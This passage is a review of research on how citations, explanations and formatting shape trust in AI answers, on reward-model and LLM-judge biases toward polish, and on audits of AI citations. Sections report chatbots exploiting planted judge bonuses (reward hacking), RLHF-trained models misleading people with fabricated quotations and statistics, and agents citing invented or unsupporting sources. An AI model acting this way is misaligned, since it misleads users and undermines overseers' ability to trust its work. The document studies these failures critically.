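Ding and colleagues write in their abstract that citations raised trust even when they were random, but the paper contains no overall test of this. In their statistical model, adding a citation raised trust by 0.39 points and making that citation random lowered it by 0.27, a net gain of 0.13 with a rough margin of error of ±0.2. The paper directly compares random citations with no citations only where participants checked the random citations. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not significant. It is therefore unclear whether random citations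 raise trust.

It is also unclear why random citations earned less trust than relevant ones. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, just under 10%. On the others, a random citation looked exactly like a relevant one. To explain an average loss of 0.27 points, checking would have had to lower trust in the checked answers by about 2.7 points. But trust in checked answers with random citations was only about 0.6 points below the average for all cited answers, and trust did not drop on the questions that followed a check.

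Much of the 0.27 may therefore be a chance difference between groups of people. The analysis makes such differences look more reliable than they are, because it treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people. The same problem affects the main comparison between answers with and without citations, so the modest gain needs to be replicated.

Fan and colleagues provide some independent support. In nearly every subject, their participants trusted explanations with citations and statistics more than purely conceptual ones. In mathematics, explanations with equations and proofs were rated about as high. However, citations and statistics change a text's apparent content as well as its form. Neither study shows whether citations make people accept more errors, because Fan and colleagues collected only ratings, and Ding and colleagues did not sort ChatGPT's replies into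 right and wrong ones.

### Sources that people can use

Kim and colleagues did measure acceptance, and found that ratings can be a misleading guide to it. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised participants' rating of how well it had justified its answer from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, but agreement with those answers fell from 78% to 68%. With only the ratings, the researchers might have concluded that sources make errors more persuasive.

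The effect of source links on agreement differed between right and wrong answers, and the difference was statistically significant. The links helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones, with d′ rising from −0.33 to 0.15 for answers without explanations. Participants opened at least one source in about a quarter of the cases where sources were available, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they had opened a source, 24% if they had sources but didn't open them, and 19.5% if they had no sources.

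The study found no sign that unopened links made people more gullible. But participants chose whether to click, so careful people may have clicked more often. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that poor or fake sources could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested how 162 people judged AI-generated answers when given the original document, selected passages from it, or supporting text written by a language model. Those with the model's text accepted more answers. They also judged wrong answers less accurately, by 1.2 standard deviations compared with the document group and 1.8 compared with the passage group. These effects are very large, but they can't be attributed to polish alone, because a source passage lets readers see that an answer has no support, while a model's supporting text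 may repeat the mistake.

Showing people more detailed evidence doesn't always change how much they rely on AI. In the *PaperTrail* experiment, 26 people used both an ordinary interface and one that matched each claim to its evidence. They reported less trust in language models with the second, but their reliance did not change significantly. The display may have made people doubt the model while making the system as a whole seem more trustworthy. With so few people, the experiment could also have missed a real change in reliance.

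Telling people about an answer's weaknesses had a clearer effect on ratings in *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026). The experiment studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and writes an answer from them. The researchers made one answer in each pair better supported or more complete, and crowd workers indicated which they trusted more. The workers then saw the same pair with truthful notes on each answer's sources, the support for its claims, or what it had left out.

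Workers favoured the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 with them. Some commented that they preferred the weaker answer because it was clearer or more practical. Specific examples sometimes made an answer seem trustworthy, whether or not the examples were accurate.

The notes were blunt, however. Reading that an answer had "no traceable origin" comes close to being told which answer to choose. Only 21 workers took part, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. The weaker answers were also not necessarily false, so the experiment measured preference for better-supported text, not the ability to catch errors.

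### Page design and format

Putting the same text on a more official-looking page does not necessarily make it seem more credible. In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023), Huschens, Briesch and colleagues had 606 people read four short encyclopedia-style texts. One group saw them in ChatGPT's interface, another on a page that looked like Wikipedia, and a third as plain text. Median competence ratings were between 4.25 and 4.33 out of 5 in all three groups, the median trustworthiness rating was 4.25 in each, and none of the differences was significant.

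Participants rated ChatGPT's texts as clearer than Wikipedia's, but not as more competent or trustworthy. This is consistent with the weak effects of ease of reading in the experiments on human-written statements.

The null result on page design has a narrow scope. All the texts were accurate and covered uncontroversial topics, such as Canada and the Academy Awards, and the ratings were already so high that an impressive page could hardly have raised them. Design may matter more when a reader is unsure about the content. The experiment suggests that a familiar page adds little to text that already seems sound.

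*Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025) compared formats for explaining an AI system's advice. The 213 participants adjusted the settings of a simulated machine to make soft-boiled eggs. They worked first without explanations, then with advice on which settings to change, presented as a bar chart, a list of rules, or sentences. They produced a perfect egg in 29% of tasks without explanations and 54% with them. The three formats did not differ significantly in success or trust.

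Practice may account for some of the improvement, since everyone first worked without explanations. It can't explain why the formats performed alike, because different people used each one. With 71 people per format, the study could have missed a modest difference in trust. Participants also learned after each attempt whether the egg was overcooked or undercooked, so they could judge the advice by its results, which someone who asks a chatbot a medical question usually can't do.

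Fan and colleagues tested visual emphasis, such as highlighting and tables, in explanations of AI answers. For most subjects, emphasis made little difference to trust, but it raised trust in answers about mathematics and logic, where structure may help people follow the steps. The study spread about 8,200 ratings across 126 combinations of emphasis and several other features, so its overall comparison of emphasised and plain text is more dependable than its ranking of individual combinations.

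None of these experiments changed only the headings or numbered points in a chatbot's answer, and none replaced plain words with technical ones. The rules in the egg experiment come closest to a numbered list, but they guided a task with immediate feedback.

### More acceptance or worse judgment?

Of the cues tested in these experiments, explanations have the strongest evidence, and they mostly change how readily people agree with the AI. Kim and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both found this in people's decisions, and Steyvers and colleagues found the same pattern in confidence. No study here gives good evidence that people are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when they see an explanation than when they see only the answer. The evidence that citations raise ratings is fairly consistent, but it is of little use for judging whether people accept errors. Real links are the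 only addition that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones in a large experiment, by giving them something to check.

The pattern resembles that for human-written text, where an apparent extra cause or extra piece of work raised ratings but difficult wording did not. People seem to respond more to what looks like additional support for an answer than to how the page looks. This is some evidence that readers are mostly reasonable, but it also explains why they are exposed to an AI that can write a plausible explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

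Theta was right only half the time, far less often than a current chatbot would be on most everyday questions. Extra agreement would do less harm with a more accurate AI. The table below shows the share of participants' final answers that were correct in that experiment, and what the share would have been if Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way.

| Form of Theta's answer | Correct final answers, Theta right 50% of the time | Correct final answers, Theta right 90% of the time |
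|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| With explanation | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| With sources | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 51.5% | 74.2% |

People who see only an explanation accept more of the wrong answers from Theta, the AI, than people who see only sources, whether or not Theta is reliable. Explanations are still more useful when Theta is reliable, because they stop people from rejecting good answers. When it is unreliable, sources alone work best because they help people reject errors.

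## Do training and ranking reward models for looking expert?

Developers train chatbots partly on judgments about which of two answers is better, and leaderboards rank finished chatbots in much the same way. People and automated judges often choose a structured answer over a plain one with the same content, so training can teach chatbots to structure their answers. People mostly dislike jargon, though, and reward models, which imitate human judgments, score answers roughly the same with or without it. When one of the two answers is wrong, neat formatting seldom misleads recent automated judges on school mathematics, but fabricated citations mislead them fairly often.

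### From comparisons to a reward

A reward model is usually a language model altered to produce a number instead of text. The earlier formula for a rater's choice depends on the difference between two answers' scores. For answers R₁ and R₂ with scores r₁ and r₂, it is:

P(R₁ preferred to R₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the model's scores to make the raters' recorded choices as likely as possible. For each pair, it reduces −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is large when the model scores the rejected answer higher.

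Raters often record only which answer they preferred, not why. If the preferred answers tended to be more accurate and to have more bullet points, the reward model may learn to score both highly.

The developer then uses the scores to train the chatbot. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the chatbot from drifting too far from its original behaviour. In theory, the best trade-off between score and penalty is:

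new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

A smaller β means a weaker penalty.

The formula helps explain why formatting is easier to change than quality. In the earlier invented example of raters' choices, polish was worth 0.20 points and correctness 0.16. Suppose β is 0.1 and the chatbot polishes 30% of its answers before training. Training multiplies the odds of polish by e² ≈ 7.4, so 76% of its answers end up polished. The same training raises the share of right answers from 50% to 83% on a question the chatbot gets right half the time, but only from 1% to 5% on a hard question. This kind of training amplifies what a model already does, and most models can already add headings to any answer.

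### Pairs that differ in one feature

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tests which features preference models favour, using counterfactual pairs of answers for length, structure (such as lists), jargon, vagueness, and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). The pairs help separate these features, since long answers often have more structure and technical terms too.

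For each feature, such as jargon, the researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 questions and then rewrite each answer to add the feature. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to remove the feature, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. They left the original answers out of the comparison because rewriting can accidentally change other things. This method comes from *RATE* (2024). In the paper's illustration, a plain sentence says that exercise helps to maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight, and the jargon version uses the terms "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis".

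The pairs are still imperfect. That jargon version mentions the breakdown of fat, which the plain one does not, and the example of a longer answer adds a recommendation to exercise for 30 minutes a day. The appendix also has the instruction for removing sycophancy where the one for removing structure should be. This is probably a copying error, but if the researchers used that instruction, the supposedly unstructured answers may have kept some of their structure.

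Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For vagueness, the researchers judged the pairs themselves. They tested four reward models and three general language models acting as judges. They measured skew, which is how often a model chose the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration, which is how often its choice differed from the human majority's. Miscalibration here is unrelated to the calibration of confidence discussed earlier.

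The reward models chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs. People chose it about as often, so miscalibration was only about 15%. The models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people.

Skew does not show how strong a preference is. A reward model that scored all answers equally, except for a 0.001-point bonus for lists, would rank the list higher every time, but such a small bonus would hardly affect a chatbot's training.

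For jargon and vagueness, miscalibration, the share of pairs in which reward models and people chose differently, was above 50%. The reward models didn't favor jargon, since they chose the jargon version in 47.5% of pairs, but people chose it in only 20.9%. Unrelated choices would have differed in about 49% of pairs, so the reward models' choices were no guide to people's. People disliked jargon, as Oppenheimer's experiments on complex wording also found, and the reward models did not show that dislike.

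Across all five features, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's, but the difference in sign matters more than the ratio, because people on average slightly preferred the version with less of the feature.

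The four reward models had learned from the same collection of comparisons. In a sample of 2,500 of these, raters chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained jargon. The raters may not have liked the jargon itself, since technical terms in ordinary answers may go along with more detail or better knowledge. When the researchers isolated the jargon, people usually rejected it. The reward models may have learned jargon as a cue to quality that was somewhat valid in the training data, then applied it to pairs where it had no validity.

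### What a repair changed

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with extra training pairs. They took comparisons in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They trained the models on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature, and in most of these only the rejected answer had the feature.

The average gap between the models' skew and people's skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Average miscalibration fell less, from 39.4% to 32.5%. The models' scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

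| Feature | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from chance. The apparent setback for structure occurred because the models' ratings of lists already matched people's, and training on the new pairs made the models rate lists lower.

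The repaired models still disagreed with the human majority in about a third of pairs, but some of this is unavoidable because people also disagreed with one another. The agreement rate reported for jargon implies that all three judges made the same choice in only about a third of the pairs that had a clear majority. With so few judges per pair, even a model that perfectly predicted the general public's preferences would often have disagreed with most of the judges.

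### How a few hundred comparisons created a preference for lists

An older experiment shows how little biased data it takes to bias a reward model. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started with 71,600 comparisons and removed those containing the format under study. A reward model trained on the rest chose answers with lists over the same answers without them 51% of the time. The researchers then added pairs in which the version with a list was labeled as better.

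| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Preference for lists |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 71.5% |
| 0.70% (about 500 pairs) | 77.5% |
| 1.40% (about 1,000 pairs) | 79.5% |

Adding 0.70% of pairs that favoured bold type raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88.0%.

The small percentages make reward models look more fragile than they are. The added pairs were the only comparisons in the data that involved lists, and the answer with the list won in all of them. In ordinary data, lists also appear in losing answers, which would weaken the preference for lists that a model learns.

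Zhang and colleagues then used such reward models to train chatbots. In one method, the chatbot wrote five answers to each question, and training pushed it towards the highest-scoring answer and away from the lowest-scoring one. Llama-3-8B already used lists and bold type often, and this training made it use them more, even with the reward model trained on the filtered data. In a model that started out using lists and bold much less, methods that kept scoring new answers as the chatbot changed increased their use more than a single round did. This is direct evidence that preference training can make chatbots format more heavily, though they must have learned how to write lists in earlier training.

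One remedy was to train the reward model to produce separate scores for quality and format, and to penalise any correlation between the quality score and the number of list items or bold words. This reduced the preference for lists from 92.5% to 54.0% with little or no loss on other tests. Deleting every comparison that contained lists or bold type was a worse remedy, because it removed 57% of the data and made the reward model perform worse.

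Retraining a reward model to remove other biases does not necessarily reduce its bias toward formatting. Zhang and colleagues also tested a model that other researchers had retrained to remove several biases, not including formatting. Its preference for lists was 84%, compared with 68.5% for the model it was based on.

Leaderboards create a similar incentive. In about 50,000 votes from the Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous chatbots, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that used GPT-4 as the judge, the averages were 325 and 239. The longer answers may well have been better, so these figures alone don't show a bias. The Arena also offers style control, which adjusts for length and formatting.

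### Automated judges since 2025

Newer judges still tend to prefer formatted text. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five language models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the markup chatbots use for headings, lists and bold type. The judges could call a tie, which would have been the right verdict. The table shows the share of verdicts for the markdown version minus the share for plain prose, and the share for longer versions minus the share for shorter ones.

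| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Two people also judged 30 of the formatting pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, every model judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Soumik concludes that the model judges' preference reflects bias, not better readability. But with two people and 30 pairs, the human figure has a margin of error of at least 12 points, and people in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues chose structured answers about nine times in ten. How much people in general like structure is uncertain and probably depends on the question and on how plain the alternative is.

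Not all reward models still favour longer answers, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. An older one favoured long correct answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, penalised them and sometimes scored a wrong answer above a correct but wordy one.

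All five reward models favoured a confident tone. Given two wrong answers, they scored the direct one higher than one that began by admitting uncertainty. Adding such an admission to the right answer reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Training a chatbot on these scores would reward it for sounding sure even when it is guessing. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases for length and confidence by finding a direction in the reward model's internal activity that corresponded to the feature and subtracting it. This method did not solve sycophancy, where the unwanted signal was mixed with useful ones.

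A judge that prefers the more polished of two equally good answers might still reject a polished wrong one. Yin, Wu and colleagues (*The Judge Can Debias Itself*, 2026) tested this with 500 pairs of answers for each of several cues. They gave the wrong answer professional formatting, assertive wording or fabricated citations, and left the right answer plain or made it sound hesitant. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer, compared with 50% for guessing.

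| Judge | Professional formatting | Assertive wording | Fabricated citations | Citations, after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6% | 99.0% | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 92.4% | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 91.2% | 92.8% | 51.0% | 74.8% |

Formatting rarely led these judges to choose a wrong answer. However, the formatting pairs were school mathematics problems, which the judges could solve themselves, so the result doesn't show that they would resist a well-formatted error on a subject they knew less about.

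The citations lowered accuracy much more than assertive wording did. Gemma was right 92.8% of the time when the wrong answer was merely confident, but did no better than chance when it came with references. Both sets of pairs came from the same collection of questions about common misconceptions, so harder questions are unlikely to explain the difference. A judge without access to the literature can't check a reference, much like a reader who doesn't open the link.

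Warning the judge in advance about citations helped considerably. But every citation in this test belonged to a wrong answer, so a judge that always picked the answer without citations would have scored 100%. We therefore can't tell whether the warning improved the judge's judgment or just made it distrust references in general, which would do harm where the references are real. Asking the judge to criticise its own verdict afterwards helped less. Claude often identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still described its original choice as unbiased.

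### Rubrics and checkable answers

Developers can have a judge score each answer against a rubric instead of asking which answer is better overall. A rubric is a list of criteria, such as whether a medical reply mentions a particular warning sign. This makes it harder for an answer to score well on appearance alone, but the judge can still be biased.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted such biases in a judge to test whether a chatbot would exploit them. The judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contained a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a particular output structure. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on instruction-following tasks and health questions. In six of the eight combinations of task and feature, the model learned to get the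 bonus while its score without the bonus levelled off or fell.

The structure bonus was surprisingly hard to exploit. On the instruction-following tasks, the model began to exploit the word bonus at about training step 116 and the structure bonus at about step 301, and the structure then spread more slowly than the other features. On health questions, it never learned to exploit the structure bonus. Wang and colleagues suggest that the required structure was difficult for a small model. When they asked for it directly, Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for the other features. Formatting is therefore an easy way to earn reward only when the model can already produce it reliably, which is probably true of headings and bullet points but may not be true of a strict template.

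The model also found a bonus sooner when the feature had appeared more often in good answers early in training. If thorough answers tend to have headings anyway, a judge's bias toward headings should be one of the easier biases for a model to find.

Training with the structure bonus also made the model worse at following instructions. On a separate test of that skill, it scored 31.7 before any of this training, 33.3 after training without a planted bias, and 27.3 after training with the bonus. Because the bonus was large and deliberate, the experiment shows what can happen when a judge has such a flaw, but not how often real judges have it.

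For mathematics and code, a program can often check the final answer, and polish doesn't affect the score. *RLAR* (2026), which combines several kinds of reward, reports that chatbots trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote answers 30% longer than chatbots whose rewards came partly from fixed rules. But checking only the final answer doesn't discourage polish either, so a chatbot may still write in whatever style it had before. Most medical or legal advice has no final answer that a program could check.

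Developers can also correct the scores without retraining the reward model. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) does this for length, paragraph breaks, bold type and exclamation marks. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a language model looks during training for flaws that high-scoring answers share and low-scoring ones lack, and these flaws then incur a penalty. This method does not need a fixed list of cues. The language model is instructed to leave neutral style alone, which should avoid the overcorrection that Fein and colleagues found.

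### When approval is the target

The experiments described so far concern what models and judges prefer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes people accept more errors. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the procedure explained above, in which a reward model imitates human judgments and a chatbot learns to score well.

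Wen and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for each answer, and another to write programs. For the first, they tried a reward model based on judgments of similar arguments and a general one based on Chatbot Arena votes. The second model's reward depended on whether its programs passed the two easiest tests, which resembled the checks that people made. Then 35 people judged the answers, with access to the story and three minutes for each answer, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each.

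| Task | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after training | Mistaken judgments, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models barely became more accurate, and people became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the first row, people did worse than guessing. This is a worse result than in most of the reader experiments, where explanations mainly made people more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong.

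The trained model persuaded people partly by fabricating quotations and statistics, which they found more convincing than the original model's fabrications. One person approved an answer because the "statement and statistics" supported it. The trained model's arguments also became more consistent. Its programs, however, became harder to read, with more complex code and fewer separate functions. People then relied on a few simple tests, which the wrong programs often passed. So training on approval doesn't always make output tidier, and untidy output can also hide errors.

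A later re-examination greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward models had no access to the stories, so they could score only whether an argument sounded right. The chatbot's copies of the stories were cut so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, so training could make it more persuasive but could hardly teach it to answer correctly.

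Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer chatbot and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy. When they used the newer chatbot with the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to guessing but did not fall as the reward rose. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with people, so they did not test whether the remaining errors had become more convincing. They also found that about a third of the descriptions of the programming problems had been cut off, and that a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense code.

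The original result still shows what can happen when neither the chatbot nor its scorer can identify the right answer. Developers would try to avoid this in training, but it may happen unnoticed on questions too hard for the raters. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were actually correct, and when those models were wrong, they misled people far less often.

### Preference, belief and intent

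Bharadwaj and colleagues asked people which answer they preferred, so the raters' choices don't show that they believed whatever had the best layout. A person can prefer a list because it is quicker to read while doubting every item in it. In the human experiments on charts and page design, appearance had little effect on what people believed. Zhang and colleagues report cases in which GPT-4 chose worse content because it was better styled, but these are selected examples. If preference training increases misplaced belief, it more likely does so by encouraging confident wording, longer explanations and citations than by adding bullet points.

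A habit acquired in this way doesn't show that a model is trying to impress or deceive anyone. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains why the company's models had begun to use metaphors about goblins. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and further training spread the habit to other modes. Rewarding headings in long technical answers could likewise lead a model to use them in short factual ones.

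Wen and colleagues use "mislead" to describe an effect on people, and they stress that the developers did not intend it. They tried a detector that had been almost perfect at recognising a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs. On their own models' errors, it did little better than guessing. That may mean there was no deceptive intent to find, or only that the detector doesn't work on errors of this kind. There would be better evidence of intent if a model added more citations and technical detail when it had evidence that its answer was wrong. A model that formats every answer as a report, right or wrong, may just be repeating what earned a high score.

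## Does a polished AI document say anything about its reliability?

If a chatbot formats its right and wrong answers alike, readers cannot use the formatting to tell them apart. Few researchers have tested this directly for headings, lists or jargon, and the evidence on length is mixed. Researchers know much more about citations. In audits from 2026, most sources cited by AI systems existed, but a large share did not support the claims attached to them. Studies of scientific papers and job applications suggest that good writing has become a weaker sign of effort and ability now that anyone can get it from a chatbot.

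### Length and correctness

The obvious test is to collect a model's right and wrong answers to similar questions and count the headings, list items and technical terms in each, but there is very little evidence of this kind. Because models can add headings to any answer, there is reason to expect little difference, though this expectation is inferred from how training works rather than measured.

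Researchers have studied length more, mostly in reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, two models averaged over 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in wrong responses and under 3,000 in correct ones. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that wrong responses also tended to be longer in nearly every model it covered. Difficulty could explain much of this, because models may write more and make more mistakes on hard questions.

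*KAIO* (2025) tested models on difficult Korean questions and got a different result. For most models, right and wrong responses did not differ detectably in length, but two models wrote more when they were right. GPT-5 averaged 8,807 tokens for right answers and 5,532 for wrong ones, and Qwen3-32B averaged 10,931 and 6,570. If the lengths followed bell curves, picking the longer of one right and one wrong response would give the right one about 66% of the time for GPT-5 and 82% for Qwen3-32B. A reader would need to know the model and the type of question to judge a response by its length. Most of these tokens are probably reasoning, which many chatbots hide or shorten, so the results may not apply to the length of the visible answer.

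For factual prose, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found that longer responses contained a smaller share of correct facts. They tested three explanations: that early errors cause later ones, that the growing text makes the model less accurate, and that the model runs out of reliable knowledge. The third explained most of the decline. A longer answer can still be more informative. For example, one with 24 correct facts out of 30 contains more correct facts than one with 9 out of 10, but its error rate is twice as high.

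A small qualitative study, *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), compared four chatbots from 2025. When asked about bus passengers' rights after a delay, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 1,551 words, ChatGPT (GPT-4o) 914, DeepSeek R1 910 and Mistral's Le Chat 386. Gemini's answer was not better in proportion to its length, but Le Chat's short answer was no more reliable, because it gave rules for flights. The researchers also asked about things that did not exist. Gemini described an AI and democracy summit in Brussels in April 2025 that never happened, listed its outcomes, and cited credible sources on those topics, but none were about the event. The study used only 23 questions, so it can illustrate such errors but can't show how common they are.

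### Do the cited sources exist?

An audit of citations can check whether a source exists, whether it is about the right topic, and whether it supports the claim. *DeepTRACE* (2025), a method for auditing AI research tools, separates two further measures that are easy to confuse:

citation accuracy = citations that support their statement / all citations

citation thoroughness = citations that support their statement / all cases where a listed source supports a statement

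In its worked example, four of seven citations are accurate, so accuracy is 57%. The sources could have supported statements in ten places, so thoroughness is four out of ten, or 40%. The audits below mostly measure accuracy.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked whether cited web addresses worked. They counted an address as invented if it failed to open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. Among ten systems, the invented share ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search to 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research. Between 5% and 18% of addresses failed to open, including those of real pages that had disappeared. Rao and colleagues call their estimates of invention conservative, but gaps in the archive would inflate them, because a real page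 that nobody archived counts as invented once it goes offline.

Deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for ordinary chatbots with search. That difference comes from Gemini, which cited about 113 addresses per question, roughly 15 of them invented. OpenAI's deep-research agent invented only 3.5%.

A long list of references is a poor sign of care. On a second set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave about 11 addresses per answer, of which 4.2% failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 28, of which 9.4% failed, and GPT-5.1 gave 46, of which 8.5% failed. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) found something similar. Gemini's deep-research agent produced the most supported citations, about 111 per report, but Perplexity's citations were accurate more often.

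Invented web addresses are also the easiest of these errors to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking tool, the share of links that failed dropped below 1%, although the tool could not classify another 10% to 20%.

### Do the sources support the claims?

A citation can link to a real paper that doesn't support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions, found that only about 35 of 4,863 identifiers, or 0.7%, were invented. Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 gave real ones more than 99% of the time, and GLM-5.1 did so 85% of the time. But GLM-5.1, which also served as the judge, found that 15.9% of the real citations did not support the claim. It checked only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed support in the body of a paper.

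*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) examined research reports by 14 models, eleven of them commercial. In the commercial models' reports, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the linked pages supported a much smaller share of the claims, from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool use from 2 steps to 150, the supported share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages, so someone who clicked a few links and skimmed the pages would not have noticed the decline.

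The method probably overstates the problem. If a passage has one citation at the end, the software applies it to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the model may not have meant it to support. A true claim also fails if the cited page doesn't mention it. The percentages measure how well readers can confirm claims by following the links, not how many claims are false.

The largest of these audits is *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). In March and April 2026, the researchers put 11,200 Stack Exchange questions to ten models with search: GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro, two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, and Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Reasoning Pro. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, then judged 761,495 citations on whether the source supported the text and whether it was a suitable kind of source for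 the subject. For instance, a personal blog might be suitable for a recipe but not for medical advice.

By one count, 30.6% of citations failed on support and 27.1% on suitability. Models that did well on one often did badly on the other. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources only 8% of the time, but 42% of its citations failed on support. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose unsuitable sources 30% of the time, and 12% of its citations failed on support.

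Seo and colleagues describe the 30.6% as citations that distort their sources, but under the scoring rules, a citation failed if its source gave the text no support or only tangential support. If the text turned a cautious finding into a certain one, or even reversed it, the citation got a middle score and passed. The true share of misleading citations could therefore be higher.

Some of the difference between companies may also come from how the researchers identified the text each citation covers. Anthropic's and Google's systems return that exact text. For the other three companies, the researchers took two sentences around each citation mark, which could include a sentence the source wasn't meant to support.

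Most answers contained at least one citation that failed on support, suitability, or the fit between the source's purpose and the question. The share ranged from 71% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 96% for the reasoning version of Grok. These shares are high partly because answers contained many citations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 12.7 per answer, and 13.1% of them failed on support. If those failures were independent, an answer with that many citations would have an 83% chance of containing at least one. Only 63% of Sonnet's answers did, so the failures were somewhat concentrated in particular answers.

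Identical conclusions can have very different support. All ten models reached the same conclusion about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and every citation held up. Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of the citations failed. Readers could have told from the web addresses which sources were blogs and which were a government agency, but not whether the pages supported the answer.

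### Are answers with better citations more accurate?

Even a faulty citation could be useful if answers with citations tend to be right. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. In September 2026 they submitted 3,611 health questions and scored the summaries against criteria written by physicians.

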